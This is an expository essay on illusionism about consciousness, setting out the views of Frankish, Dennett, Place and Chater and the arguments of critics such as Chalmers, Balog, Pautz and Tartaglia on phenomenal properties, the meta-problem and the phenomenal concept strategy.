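# Illusionism about consciousness: the case for and against an inner "mental theatre"

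## What illusionists deny and what they accept

Illusionism is the view that conscious experiences lack the special felt qualities people take them to have, such as the redness of seeing red or the awfulness of a pain. Illusionists hold that these qualities only seem to exist because of how the brain keeps track of its own activity. The philosopher Keith Frankish named the view in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), and its best-known defender was the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It remains a minority position, and critics often dismiss it as a denial that anybody is conscious. Illusionists reject that description, and whether they are right to do so depends on exactly what they deny.

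Someone who closes their eyes and pictures a red apple might say that they can see an apple in their mind's eye, slightly to the left, shiny and vividly red. There are three ways to doubt this report, and people often confuse them.

A person who sees an apple may suppose that a picture of it appears somewhere inside them, as if on a screen, and that they, or some part of them, look at it there. Dennett called this supposed arrangement the Cartesian theatre, after René Descartes. Illusionists deny that any such screen or viewer exists, partly because the viewer would need another viewer inside its own head in order to see, and so on without end.

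Even someone who no longer believes in an inner screen may insist that picturing a red apple feels a certain way, and feels different from picturing a green one. Philosophers call these felt qualities phenomenal properties, or qualia. Illusionists accept that the person's mental state occurs and has many effects, including leading the person to talk about redness, but they deny that it has any qualia, such as felt redness.

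The remaining doubt is whether anything in the brain matches the person's report. Suppose a neuroscientist had a complete recording of the person's brain activity during those few seconds. According to the correspondence claim, she could, at least in principle, find a state in it that stands for a shiny red apple slightly to the left, and use that state to check what the person said. Someone who denies the claim thinks that no interpretable brain state matches the images, words and thoughts people report, and that the report is closer to a story the person makes up while telling it.

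A person can accept some of these denials and reject others. Frankish rejects the theatre and the phenomenal properties, but he assumes that on most illusionist accounts the states behind the illusion will be representations, meaning states that stand for something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. He expects them to be analogue representations tied to one sense, which encode in graded form such things as a stimulus's location, intensity and place in a space of possible qualities. A scientist could in principle learn to read such a code, so Frankish need not deny that some brain state corresponds to the pictured apple.

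The same combination appears sixty years earlier in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), by the philosopher and psychologist U. T. Place. He coined the phrase "phenomenological fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that people who describe how things look to them are describing the literal properties of objects on an internal cinema or television screen. His example was someone who reports a green after-image. Nothing in front of this person or in their brain is green, and Place thought they were only saying that they were having the sort of experience they normally have when they look at a green patch of light. But he also argued that consciousness is a process in the brain, much as lightning is a motion of electric charges. He accepted a version of the correspondence claim too, arguing that a physiologist could explain the report by finding the process that normally goes on when someone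 sees a real green patch.

The behavioural scientist Nick Chater comes close to the reverse position in *The Mind is Flat* (2018). He thinks it is natural but wrong to expect that brain scanners might one day "read off" people's beliefs, motives and feelings, because he believes there is no inner world to read. Chater can immediately give reasons about parking and carbon emissions for taking the train to London. He takes this fluency as a sign that people invent such reasons on the spot, as readers do when they explain Anna Karenina's behaviour. He still accepts a flow of momentary, very sketchy conscious experience, which he says is all there is, and this does not rule out the felt redness of the apple.

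It is less obvious that there could be felt qualities without a theatre. Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, says that realists conceive of phenomenal properties as presented to the self, like a show in a mental theatre. That fits some realists, but it doesn't seem to fit everyone who believes in qualia. A philosopher can hold that picturing an apple has a felt redness without holding that anything inside the head looks at it.

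### Two senses of "conscious", and the zombie

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1974 that an organism has conscious mental states if there is something it is like to be that organism. Philosophers now call a state phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, and they call the properties that make this so phenomenal properties. Access consciousness depends on what a state does. A pictured apple, for example, is access conscious if the person picturing it can describe it, remember it later, reason about it, or decide that it needs a leaf.

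The hard problem, as the philosopher David Chalmers named it, is to explain how brain states come to have phenomenal properties. Explaining access may also be very difficult, but scientists know how to approach it because they are looking for mechanisms that do certain jobs. Illusionists think the hard problem has no answer because it rests on the false assumption that phenomenal properties exist. They instead try to solve what Frankish calls the illusion problem, which is to explain why phenomenal properties seem to exist, and seem so vivid, if they do not.

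Philosophers clarify the contrast with an imaginary creature called a zombie, a physical and functional duplicate of a human being that has no phenomenal consciousness. In Chalmers's description, "all is dark inside". The zombie still closes its eyes and says with complete conviction that it is picturing a vividly red apple.

Frankish concedes that, in the technical sense, illusionists are saying that human beings are zombies, but he denies that this makes people dark inside. An experience can be "like something" for a person in a second sense, namely that the person represents it to themselves through introspection (whatever processes let people form judgments about their own current mental states). A zombie has exactly the same introspective mechanisms as its human twin, so in this second sense there is something it is like to be a zombie. Frankish suggests that people who find zombies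 eerily empty are unknowingly imagining creatures with poorer introspection than their own. He admits that this is easy to say and that illusionists still have to show how it can be true.

### Three options

To distinguish illusionism from its rivals, Frankish compares consciousness with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought alone. A scientist who came across an apparent case of it could respond in three ways. She could accept the power as real and revise physics to accommodate it, perhaps by positing psychic forces. She could accept that people move things with their minds, but argue that a known force such as electromagnetism explains how. Or she could conclude that nobody is moving anything by thought, and look for the trick.

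Radical realists about consciousness take phenomenal properties to be real and think that science must change fundamentally to accommodate them. Frankish counts among them dualists, who hold that the mind is something over and above the physical; neutral monists, who hold that mind and matter share a more basic nature; mysterians, who doubt that human beings can understand the connection; and people who look to new physics. Conservative realists also accept phenomenal properties but expect to explain them with existing science or a modest extension of it. Most physicalists, who think that everything is physical, are conservative realists. Illusionists think that phenomenal properties are illusory and try to explain why they seem real. They agree with radical realists that these properties, as people conceive them, are deeply anomalous, and with conservative realists that science needs no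 revolution.

The comparison is loaded, since most readers already believe that psychokinesis is a trick, and few believe that about their own headaches. It sets out the options well enough but gives no reason to choose among them, and not everyone fits them. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, agrees with Frankish that if physicalism is true then phenomenal consciousness must be an illusion, but endorses illusionism while rejecting physicalism. So an illusionist need not be a physicalist, though most are. The philosopher Katalin Balog, in *Illusionism's discontent*, prefers to call Frankish's view "conservative eliminativism", and reads the case for it as an argument that it is the least unpalatable of three defective positions.

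### Strong and weak illusionism

Many conservative realists also speak of illusion. They hold that phenomenal properties exist but lack some of the features they seem to have, such as being private, impossible to describe, or impossible to be mistaken about. Frankish calls this weak illusionism, and remarks that "weak realism" would do just as well. Strong illusionism is the view that there are no phenomenal properties, and Frankish uses "illusionism" to mean only this view.

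In the case of the apple, a weak illusionist thinks that the felt redness is real and is a physical property of the brain, and that the person's only mistake is to think it private and indescribable. A strong illusionist thinks that there is a physical property here but that it is not a felt redness of any kind. Frankish uses the term "quasi-phenomenal property" for an ordinary physical property of a brain state that introspection misrepresents as phenomenal. Quasi-phenomenal redness is whatever physical property typically causes the introspective representation of felt redness. It may be a patchwork of features with nothing in common except this effect. In an earlier paper he named the same distinctions after soft drinks, with "qualia max" for the private and indescribable kind, "diet qualia" for the weak illusionist's version, and "zero qualia" for quasi-phenomenal properties.

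Frankish's purpose is partly tactical. He argues that if people have only quasi-phenomenal properties, calling phenomenal properties real would be misleading, just as it would be misleading to call psychokinesis real because some people can fake it. Weak illusionists therefore need a notion of the phenomenal that is stronger than the quasi-phenomenal but still modest enough for existing science to explain, and Frankish doubts that one exists.

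By 2024 Frankish had changed his view of what the dispute is mainly about. Earlier he had stressed that phenomenal properties are anomalous, or that nobody can define them by what they do. He now emphasizes irreducible subjectivity, the idea that an experience has an aspect that exists only for the person having it and that no public investigation could reach. This criterion is easier to apply, but it shifts the line between illusionism and other physicalist views. Physicalists who say that felt redness is real and open to public study also reject irreducible subjectivity, and Frankish asks them how their position differs from his.

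Some people doubt that redness seems to belong to the experience, because when they look at a real apple, the redness seems to be on the apple. An outward-looking version of illusionism holds that vision represents the apple as having a felt colour, which is illusory, in addition to its real physical colour. Frankish treats this as the same basic view, except that the illusory property seems to belong to the apple instead of the experience.

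### The desktop and the forest god

The computer scientist Alan Kay used the phrase "user illusion" for the impression that a desktop interface creates. A person can drag a picture of a document onto a picture of a folder, although there is no folder inside the machine and nothing there slides. The icons correspond to the machine's structures only in an abstract, metaphorical way, but they let the person control the computer without knowing how it works. Dennett proposed that the things people find in their minds, such as an apple in the mind's eye, are something like icons. On his view, they are metaphorical representations of real events in the brain, useful for managing oneself but a poor guide to how the brain works.

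Dennett warned against extending the desktop comparison to the screen and the person in front of it, because he rejected the idea of an inner display watched by a conscious user. On his view, the illusion arises because the brain's many non-conscious subsystems have only limited access to one another, and it shows up in what the whole person judges and says about their inner life. The comparison also only partly settles the correspondence claim, since an icon does stand for something in the machine, but nobody could work out the layout of a hard disk by studying icons.

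Dennett's other comparison, from *Consciousness Explained* (1991), concerns method. He imagined a forest people who believe in a god named Feenoman, and anthropologists who study them. The anthropologists can record everything the believers hold to be true of Feenoman and treat him, for the time being, as whatever those beliefs describe, without converting or trying to prove him unreal. They can leave open what lies behind the beliefs, which might be a man in the trees or nothing at all.

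Dennett recommended the same treatment for reports of experience and called the method heterophenomenology, the phenomenology of another person. *Who's On First?* (Dennett, 2003) describes how investigators interpret a subject's sounds or button presses as judgments, then use these to catalogue what the subject believes about their own experience. The subject has complete authority over how things seem to them, but none over what is actually going on inside them. Dennett admitted that suspending ordinary trust in this way can be a little creepy. If someone runs into the laboratory shouting that the building is on fire, a strict heterophenomenologist records that subject S believes the building is on fire and asks S to say more.

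The philosopher Joseph Levine objected that the primary data of a science of consciousness are experiences themselves, and that beliefs about experiences are at best a substitute. Dennett replied that if people have experiences they do not believe they have, those experiences are as inaccessible to them as to the scientist, and so provide no usable data. If people believe in experiences they do not have, he argued, the belief is what needs explaining. This is a strong point about laboratory procedure, but it will not persuade a realist who thinks that people are aware of their own pain more directly than through belief. On that view, the experience is already part of the evidence before anyone forms a judgment about it.

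Dennett maintained that scientists already work this way, and his best example bears directly on the apple. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of line drawings and asked whether the two drawings showed the same object from different angles. Most people say they solve the task by turning one of the figures in their mind's eye. The time they took rose in a straight line with the angle between the drawings, by about one second for every 60 degrees in practised subjects. Zenon Pylyshyn and others still offered explanations that didn't involve a rotating image, and the argument went on for decades. If psychologists had simply taken the reports as true, they would have had nothing to test.

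Chalmers prefers to treat reports as a provisional guide to experience unless there is a specific reason to doubt them. He grants that both attitudes allow exactly the same experiments, and says the difference lies in how researchers interpret the results. Heterophenomenology is therefore not evidence for illusionism, because a realist can use the method too, and the Feenoman story is compatible with the discovery that Feenoman exists.

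### What illusionists keep

Illusionists accept that people see, hear and feel pain. Frankish quotes Dennett as saying that "of course, consciousness exists; it just isn't what most people think it is". Frankish adds that every organism has a subjective perspective, made up of the features of the world it can detect and the large pattern of bodily, emotional and behavioural reactions those features trigger. He considers this perspective real and thinks scientists can describe it from outside.

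The British philosopher Galen Strawson regards this as a verbal trick, in which Dennett keeps the word "consciousness" but drops its meaning. Frankish answers with the history of epilepsy. Hippocrates denied that the "sacred disease" came from the gods, but he did not deny that people had seizures, and both sides could point to the same patients. In the same way, Frankish says, if somebody punches him on the nose, he enters a state that he dislikes very much and has learned to call pain, and the dispute is about the nature of that state. This answer succeeds if pointing at examples is enough to fix the subject. Realists will say that they are pointing at the felt awfulness itself, and that Frankish has picked out something that merely accompanies it. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), a reply to his commentators, he says this begs the question, because what needs explaining is conscious experience,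 and whether it involves real felt qualities or the illusion of them is still open.

Illusionists do not want to reform everyday speech. A theatregoer who says that Lear's anguish in *King Lear* was heartbreaking is talking about the character, not the actor's gestures, and is not making a mistake, even though there was no anguish on the stage. Frankish thinks that ordinary talk about the feel of experience works the same way, except that most people believe the feel is real.

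Illusionism is narrower than eliminative materialism, whose defenders expect a mature science of the mind to drop beliefs and desires along with the rest of common-sense psychology. Frankish avoids the word "eliminativism" partly because it suggests that wider rejection. He could hardly reject beliefs, because the illusion he wants to explain consists largely in what people are disposed to believe about their experiences. Dennett accepted beliefs in a qualified way. He compared them to horsepower, which accurately measures an engine's power even though the engine contains no horses. On that account, a person can really believe that they pictured an apple even though no separate item in their brain is that belief. *Sceptical Alternatives* argues that strong illusionism, as Frankish presents it, suffers from basic confusions about its relationship to eliminative materialism. It defends a "modest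 realism" instead, which holds that experiential states exist and that people can be wrong about them.

Illusionism is also distinct from the thesis that the visual world is a "grand illusion", which holds that people see much less detail, and see it much less stably, than they suppose. The usual evidence is change blindness, the failure to notice large changes in a picture. The grand illusion thesis is about how much people experience, whereas illusionism is about what kind of thing an experience is, so an illusionist could think that vision is as rich as it seems. Frankish does draw some support from the experiments, because they suggest that people can be badly wrong about their own conscious experience. Chater builds on the same research and, according to a review by Blackmore and Troscianko (2019), extends the grand illusion from vision to the whole mind.

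### From Ryle to Kammerer

Illusionism is a recent name for mostly older ideas. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the picture of the mind as a private theatre. He held that "seeing" a cat in the mind's eye requires neither an inner cat nor an act of seeing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ryle on Imagination*, he compared this to a murder on stage, which has no victim and is not a murder. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett, who studied under Ryle, credits Ryle's book with trying to clear up the confusions about mental events that had kept philosophers swinging for centuries between dualism and its opposite. The encyclopedia's *Mental Imagery* lists other writers who rejected inner pictures, from 1914 to 2009, including Sartre, Skinner and Pylyshyn. Able defenders of inner pictures, such as the psychologist Stephen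 Kosslyn, have answered them.

Place's paper followed in 1956, and in 1959 J. J. C. Smart's "Sensations and Brain Processes" set out to defend Place's thesis against objections Place had not considered. Frankish counts both men as forerunners who denied phenomenal properties. This is a reasonable but perhaps generous reading of Place. The phenomenal properties he called "mythological" were those of supposed objects in an inner field, such as a green after-image that is literally green. He also said that statements about pains and how things look refer to inner processes that really occur. The question of whether there is something it is like to undergo those processes uses Nagel's vocabulary, which came eighteen years after Place's paper.

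Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* (1991) brought together the Cartesian theatre, the user illusion and Feenoman. Frankish's 2016 paper gave the scattered defenders of such views a common name and a common problem. The most recent extended statement is François Kammerer's *House of Mirrors*, which Oxford University Press scheduled for October 2026 with a free electronic edition. Kammerer argues that the illusion of phenomenal consciousness is stronger and much harder to grasp than any perceptual illusion, and he proposes a theory called Meta-Cartesianism to explain why.

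## The philosophical arguments for an illusion

Illusionists' arguments support different denials. The argument that an inner observer would need an observer of its own counts against the mental theatre but not against phenomenal properties, while the other arguments count against phenomenal properties. None of them shows that the brain contains nothing matching an apple that someone imagines, though Dennett's story about two coffee tasters comes close to showing this for one kind of report.

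### The observer's observer

Suppose that seeing an apple consists in an inner observer looking at an inner picture of the apple. A regress follows:

1. Whenever anyone sees something, an inner observer sees an inner picture of it.
2. The inner observer's own seeing is no exception.
3. So inside the inner observer a second observer sees a second picture, inside that one a third sees a third, and so on without end.
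4. People do see apples, and no head contains an endless series of observers.
5. So seeing does not consist in an inner observer's seeing. At some point it must consist in processes that do not themselves see.

If seeing must eventually be explained by such processes, adding an observer to watch them explains nothing. Dennett concluded that many parts of the brain, none of them intelligent, share the work of seeing. Once one part has made a discrimination, such as registering that an edge is curved, no other part has to make it again for an inner observer.

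A defender of inner pictures can reject premise 2. A computer program can search a stored photograph for faces without seeing anything the way a person does, and some mechanism in the brain might scan an inner picture in the same way. This objection seems right. The regress argument rules out an inner audience, but not an inner display used by mechanisms that don't see.

Critics object that an illusion seems to need somebody to fool. Frankish grants that some system in the brain may generate representations of sensory states, but he doesn't think anything has to watch them. In his view, being impressed by the illusion consists of many reactions in many subsystems, and the illusion fools nothing smaller than the whole organism, or at least its central nervous system.

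Frankish even allows something like an inner show. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey has proposed that evolution shaped feedback loops in the brain which seem otherworldly to the creature that monitors them. Frankish lists four differences between this show and the Cartesian theatre. First, the show has no phenomenal properties, although the brain represents it as having them. Second, the loops are new events, not a second showing of information the brain already has. Third, the systems that detect the loops need only represent them. Fourth, there doesn't have to be a single official version, and he imagines fringe events all over town instead of one show in a central auditorium.

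### Would people say the same things anyway?

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers set out a simple argument against phenomenal properties. He does not accept it, but he admits its force, and Frankish has taken it over for illusionism. The idea is familiar from debates about gods and UFOs. If a weather balloon and a nervous witness explain a sighting completely, the sighting is no longer a reason to believe in spacecraft. Applied to consciousness, the argument runs:

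1. If causes that have no connection with a thing fully explain people's claims and beliefs about it, those claims and beliefs are no evidence for it, and it is reasonable to think it illusory.
2. Physical processes in the brain fully explain what people say and believe about phenomenal properties.
3. Phenomenal properties, if they are non-physical, have no connection with those processes.
4. So what people say and believe is no evidence for non-physical phenomenal properties, and it is reasonable to think them illusory.

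Many opponents of physicalism accept the second and third premises, because they think a person's zombie twin would describe its experiences in the same words and with the same conviction. As it stands, the argument is a problem only for these opponents. Physicalists who believe in phenomenal properties identify them with some of the brain processes in premise 2, so on this view, these properties do help to cause the reports.

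Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, gave the argument a more general form. The meta-problem is to explain, without mentioning consciousness, why people find consciousness so hard to explain. A solution would seem to explain beliefs about consciousness in a way that is "independent" of consciousness. In Chalmers's version of the argument, if such an explanation exists, those beliefs are unjustified. He compares this with Richard Joyce's argument that moral beliefs are unjustified because evolutionary pressures produced them.

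Chalmers has three replies. First, he argues that a belief about one's own experience partly consists of that experience, so an explanation that leaves experience out explains only the disposition to make certain judgments, not the belief. Second, he holds that direct acquaintance with experience justifies such beliefs, whatever caused them. His third reply concerns what makes an explanation of a belief "independent" of the thing believed in. Neuroscientists could explain a person's beliefs about tables entirely in terms of brain activity, without mentioning tables, and the same brain activity could in principle occur in a world with no tables. Those beliefs are still justified, because tables do cause them. To debunk a belief, one needs an explanation in which the thing believed in neither causes nor makes up any of the processes involved. Chalmers is attracted to a view on which consciousness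 does cause beliefs about consciousness, because it underlies the relevant processes and produces their effects.

The point about tables is the strongest of the three, since a philosopher can accept it without accepting anything else that Chalmers believes. But he concedes that it leaves some discomfort, and he turns the discomfort into a further argument:

1. Some explanation independent of consciousness accounts for people's intuitions about consciousness.
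2. If so, and if the intuitions are correct, their correctness is a coincidence.
3. Their correctness is not a coincidence.
4. So the intuitions are not correct.

Someone who believes that consciousness accompanies brain processes, but that the same processes could have occurred without it, has to say that people's beliefs about their own consciousness are correct only by luck. Chalmers (2020) returned to these matters in *Debunking Arguments for Illusionism about Consciousness*, one of three articles replying to commentators on the earlier paper.

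One of those commentators, Pautz (2020), doubts in *Consciousness and Coincidence* that the mere possibility of the processes occurring without consciousness creates a problem. Suppose that experiences are identical with certain carbon-based brain states, and that creatures with silicon brains run the same computations and make the same reports. On this theory, the silicon creatures have no experiences. But they differ from us only in what their brains are made of, and it is no miracle that human brains contain carbon.

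Pautz thinks that coincidence is a serious problem only if experiences are distinct from physical and functional states, by their nature give people reasons to believe and want things, and cannot affect the physical world. If all three assumptions hold, it is strange that experiences and behaviour match. Different laws could have linked the brain state that people get from eating oranges to the taste of rotten flesh, and people would still have reached for more oranges and called them delicious. Pautz thinks the same difficulty arises for physicalists who treat experiences as something over and above the physical states that necessarily produce them. Physicalists who identify experiences with brain states avoid it, but they must give up the idea that pain is bad by its very nature.

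Balog disputes the claim that an independent explanation exists. Nobody has one yet, and in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, Balog (2023) argues that the sort Chalmers hopes for would not work. She imagines yogis who can pick out their own brain states directly as they occur, somewhat as people with blindsight can respond to objects they say they do not see. The yogis find nothing special about these states. Their concepts seem to fit Chalmers's outline of the mechanism but produce no puzzlement, so the outline cannot explain why experience puzzles everybody else. Balog adds that if neuroscientists do one day fully explain the puzzlement, their explanation may well include consciousness under a neural description, even if it never uses the word.

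An illusionist can answer the point about yogis by adding to the mechanism. Frankish suggests that people combine an ability to recognise their sensory states with a general theory that such states have simple, immediately known inner qualities. On this account, the yogis have the ability but not the theory. This is only a sketch, and it does not answer Balog's other point, which raises the limit on the 1996 argument again. Debunking works against phenomenal properties that have no effects, but not against properties that turn out to be brain states.

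### What the debunking argument does to a probability

Even where the argument works, it proves less than it seems to. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let H be the hypothesis that phenomenal properties exist, and let R be the fact that people report them. Someone starts out 90 per cent sure of H. Suppose that the debunkers are right and the reports are equally likely whether or not the properties exist, with a probability of 0.8 either way. By Bayes's rule, the probability of H given the reports is

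(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9.

Nothing has changed, and any other shared value above zero would give the same result. A person who starts at 0.1 also stays at 0.1.

How far her confidence should fall depends on where the 0.9 came from. If she began at 0.5 and rose to 0.9 because she thought the reports nine times as likely if the properties exist, then learning that the reports are equally likely either way should return her to 0.5, which leaves her undecided. To conclude that phenomenal properties are an illusion, she also needs a reason to start with a low probability, as most people do with ghosts.

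A realist may object that her evidence was the experience itself, not the reports. Since the experience could not have occurred if H were false, this evidence raises the probability of H to 1 from any starting probability above zero. An illusionist will answer that she has only a strong conviction of having such evidence, and that her zombie twin would have the conviction too. The calculation can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what her evidence is.

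White reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*. All the main positions on the hard problem can give some account of why people make these reports, and White argues that nobody can tell which account is correct without first assuming one of the positions. Chalmers rates the argument more highly. He thinks the best arguments for illusionism depend on a physical or functional solution to the meta-problem, and he has said that if he were a materialist he would be an illusionist.

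### Anomaly

Illusionists get their low starting point from the strangeness of phenomenal properties. Frankish's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If a property resists physical explanation, or shows up from only one viewpoint, the simplest explanation is that it is illusory.
2. Phenomenal properties resist physical explanation, and they show up only in introspection.
3. People could be mistaken in thinking that phenomenal properties exist.
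4. So phenomenal properties are probably illusory.

Humphrey gives a good example of a property that appears from only one viewpoint. The Penrose triangle is a drawing of a solid object that cannot exist in three dimensions. The psychologist Richard Gregory built an ungainly wooden object that looks like a solid Penrose triangle from exactly the right angle. It would baffle only someone who had to stay at that angle and couldn't walk around it.

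Premise 2 rests on the arguments that dualists use against physicalism, and Balog shows that an illusionist needs to change them only slightly. Dualists argue that zombies are conceivable, that whatever is conceivable in this way is possible, that physicalism is false if zombies are possible and people really are phenomenally conscious, and that people really are phenomenally conscious. They conclude that physicalism is false. The illusionist keeps the first three steps, adds that physicalism is true, and concludes that people are not phenomenally conscious. Both arguments are valid. A philosopher's choice between them depends on whether she is surer of physicalism or of her own experience, and Balog is surer of experience.

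*Establishing Illusionism* (2019) reduces the reasoning to two premises, that phenomenal consciousness is or seems anomalous and that theorists should explain it with existing resources, without major revisions. Strong illusionists need the claim that it is anomalous, because if it only seems so, a conservative realist can accept both premises and keep looking for an ordinary explanation.

The strongest objection to premise 1 is that scientists have sometimes been right to accept an anomaly. Nineteenth-century physicists could not explain electromagnetism in mechanical terms, so they added new basic quantities to physics instead of dismissing it as an illusion. *Could Consciousness be an Illusion?* (2014), a blog post from a conference Dennett attended, goes further and denies that there is an anomaly. It argues that neuroscience describes what the brain does, not what the brain is like in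 itself. If experience belongs to what the brain is in itself, nobody should expect neuroscientists to find it.

In response to the appeal to physics, Frankish argues that the demand for new science here comes from a single human source. Many instruments detect magnetic fields, but only introspection detects phenomenal properties, and he thinks the usual presumption against radical theories should be especially strong when the pressure for them comes from something so parochial. He considers the idea that experience is the inner nature of matter extravagant, because it preserves the causal power of experience only by making all physical causation phenomenal. In a 2019 comment quoted in Closer To Truth's *Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, he similarly argues that the realist answer would probably need either dualism or a mysterious intrinsic subjectivity, while the illusionist answer assumes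 far less.

Simplicity is a good reason to prefer a theory only if the theory covers all the evidence, and the realist will again say that illusionism leaves some out. Chalmers has put this objection as an argument in the style of G. E. Moore, who held that he was more certain of having hands than of any sceptical premise. In Chalmers's version, people obviously have phenomenal experiences, so illusionism is false, however good the case for it. Kammerer, in *How can you be so sure?* (2022), replies that defenders of this argument cannot maintain that its crucial premise has the kind of support it needs.

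Frankish also claims that phenomenal properties are so strange that even a remote possibility of error about them would be enough to favour illusionism. This is too hasty, because if the chance of error were one in a million, the properties would have to be enormously strange to outweigh that improbability. Illusionists need to show that error is a realistic possibility, and they have a separate argument for that.

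### How anyone could be wrong about it

1. A property can affect what a person thinks, says, remembers and feels only if the person's mind represents it.
2. Representations can be inaccurate.
3. Nobody can check the accuracy of introspective representations by introspection.
4. So, for all that introspection can tell anyone, phenomenal properties may not exist.

Frankish supports premise 1 with an imaginary creature that has phenomenal properties but no introspective representations of them. It could not report its pains, dread them, remember them or form any belief about them, so it hardly seems to be in pain at all. Even someone who has phenomenal properties therefore needs representations to know about them. The argument's conclusion is only that a mistake is possible, but combined with the argument from anomaly, it is supposed to make a mistake likely. Unlike the other arguments, this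 argument assumes that introspection represents something in the brain, however badly, so it is hard to reconcile with a denial of the correspondence claim.

The philosopher Derk Pereboom argues that it is an open possibility that introspection represents experiences as having a qualitative nature they lack. He calls this the qualitative inaccuracy hypothesis, and he makes it easier to believe by comparing it with an old and respectable account of colour. On that account, vision represents the red of an apple's skin as a quality resembling the sensation that the apple causes. The skin has no such quality. It reflects some wavelengths more than others, so vision misrepresents every coloured thing in the same way. Pereboom thinks his hypothesis sounds less credible than the claim about apples because people can check their eyes with instruments or by moving to another position, and they cannot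 do the same with introspection.

The comparison with colour is helpful but does not by itself establish strong illusionism. When scientists learned that colours depend on minds, they still called apples red, taking "red" to name whatever property of surfaces causes people to see red. A philosopher might treat "phenomenal" the same way, and Pereboom himself uses the term for whatever properties introspection picks out. Frankish thinks this would cause confusion, since people hear a dualist meaning in the word. The two cases also differ in that those who denied that felt redness was in the apple could locate it in the mind, but an illusionist who denies that it is in the mind has nowhere left to locate it. Realists conclude that the seeming must itself be an experience.

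Ross (2016), in *Illusionism and the Epistemological Problems Facing Phenomenal Realism*, argues that realists are committed to the possibility of error anyway. If phenomenal properties are real, the facts about them do not depend on what anyone believes, so a person could have false beliefs about them. *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, another defence of illusionism, likewise separates two things that the ordinary notion of phenomenal consciousness combines: a state that is like something for the subject, and the subject's knowledge of what it is like.

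Chalmers tries to close this gap with acquaintance, a basic relation that a person has to any phenomenal property simply by having it. Because the relation involves no intermediate process, there is none that could go wrong. Frankish objects that the person must still represent the property to think or talk about it, and that this representation lacks the certainty of acquaintance. He concludes that acquaintance makes no difference to anything the person thinks or says. He also doubts that a complex organism could be acquainted with anything in this sense, since in cognitive science information is available to an organism only when parts of the organism represent it.

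Balog closes the gap differently. On her account, when a person attends to a feeling of excitement and thinks about it, the concept she uses contains that very feeling, so she could not have the concept without the feeling. Frankish doubts that containment does what Balog wants, and points out that mixing iron filings into a symbol would not make it a symbol for iron. Some mechanism would have to detect what the symbol contains, and it could make errors. Balog would say that the iron is irrelevant to what the symbol means, whereas the feeling gives the concept its meaning. That reply is coherent, but it is a theory of how such concepts get their meaning, and one can reasonably ask for evidence that it is true. Balog's evidence is that anyone who can form the concept can tell that it is true, which an illusionist will count as another introspective report.

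Tartaglia, an illusionist but not a physicalist, raises a different worry. If introspective judgments correspond to nothing like what they describe, then a person who judges that there is a vivid red patch has no evidence for it. Tartaglia likens the urge to make such judgments to Tourette's syndrome. He asks why, in that case, anyone should trust physics, which people built up from conscious experience. Similarly, if scholars found that a book central to a thousand years of Egyptology was completely unreliable, they would have to doubt much of what they thought they knew about Egypt.

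This would be a serious problem if illusionists held that experience tells people nothing about the world, but they claim only that introspection misdescribes what experiences are like. A person can have a wrong theory of how her thermometer works and still read the temperature correctly. Tartaglia thinks this distinction does not help, because people are aware of their experiences only through the aspects that illusionists call illusory. But physicists check their theories against instruments and one another far more than against the felt quality of what they see.

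### Diet qualia

So far the illusionist has been arguing mostly against people who think that phenomenal properties are strange. A conservative realist accepts the properties, denies that they are strange, and seems to avoid all the trouble. Frankish argues that this position does not hold together:

1. Conservative realists believe that phenomenal properties exist and that existing science can explain them.
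2. To make them explicable, they drop the claims that phenomenal properties are private, indescribable and intrinsic.
3. After this, either nothing remains except a physical property that makes people judge that their experiences have a felt quality, or a real felt quality remains as well.
4. If nothing else remains, the view is illusionism under another name.
5. If a real felt quality remains, the hard problem remains with it.
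6. So conservative realism collapses into illusionism or fails to explain what it promised to explain.

Frankish calls the supposed middle option "diet qualia" and argues that nobody has described anything between full-strength qualia and none. He finds covert illusionism in many physicalist theories. According to higher-order perception theory, for example, a state is conscious when the brain perceives it by a sort of inner sense. This may explain why a creature would be convinced that its states had an intrinsic quality, but Frankish thinks it explains only the conviction. Tartaglia more bluntly compares conservative realists to people trying to show that a square and a circle are two conceptions of the same shape.

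Most physicalists who resist this use some version of the phenomenal concept strategy, which started with the philosopher Brian Loar in 1990. They say that the gap between brains and feelings lies in people's concepts and not in the world, because people have two very different ways of thinking about the same state.

Balog's version traces the gap to the concepts we use to think about our own experiences. Once chemists know that water is H2O, they can work out why water is transparent and drinkable, because the ordinary concept of water is largely a concept of something that behaves in those ways. The concept that a person forms by attending to her own excitement contains no information about what excitement does. It picks out the excitement by including it, which gives her a rich and direct grasp of what excitement is like. She can't derive facts about neurons from this concept, or the concept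 from facts about neurons. She will therefore find it baffling that the excitement could be a brain state, even if it is one. On this account, her bafflement is not evidence against physicalism, so it gives the illusionist no reason to deny the feeling.

Chalmers poses a dilemma for this strategy, which ascribes some special feature to phenomenal concepts. If a physical duplicate of a human being could conceivably lack that feature, then physics does not explain it, and the gap now lies there. If a duplicate could not conceivably lack it, then zombies have the feature too, and it cannot explain why human beings are in a different position from zombies.

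Balog replies that we can describe the feature in two ways. In phenomenal terms, the concept contains a feeling. We can conceive of a duplicate that lacks this, so a gap remains, but the strategy predicts that gap. In neural terms, one brain state is part of another. No duplicate could lack that, and the neural description doesn't explain anyone's bafflement, because people are baffled only when they think of the feeling as a feeling. Neither result is a problem for the strategy, provided that conceivable things can be impossible. Chalmers denies that they can. Balog says that each side can defend itself if allowed its own starting assumption, and she calls the result a stalemate.

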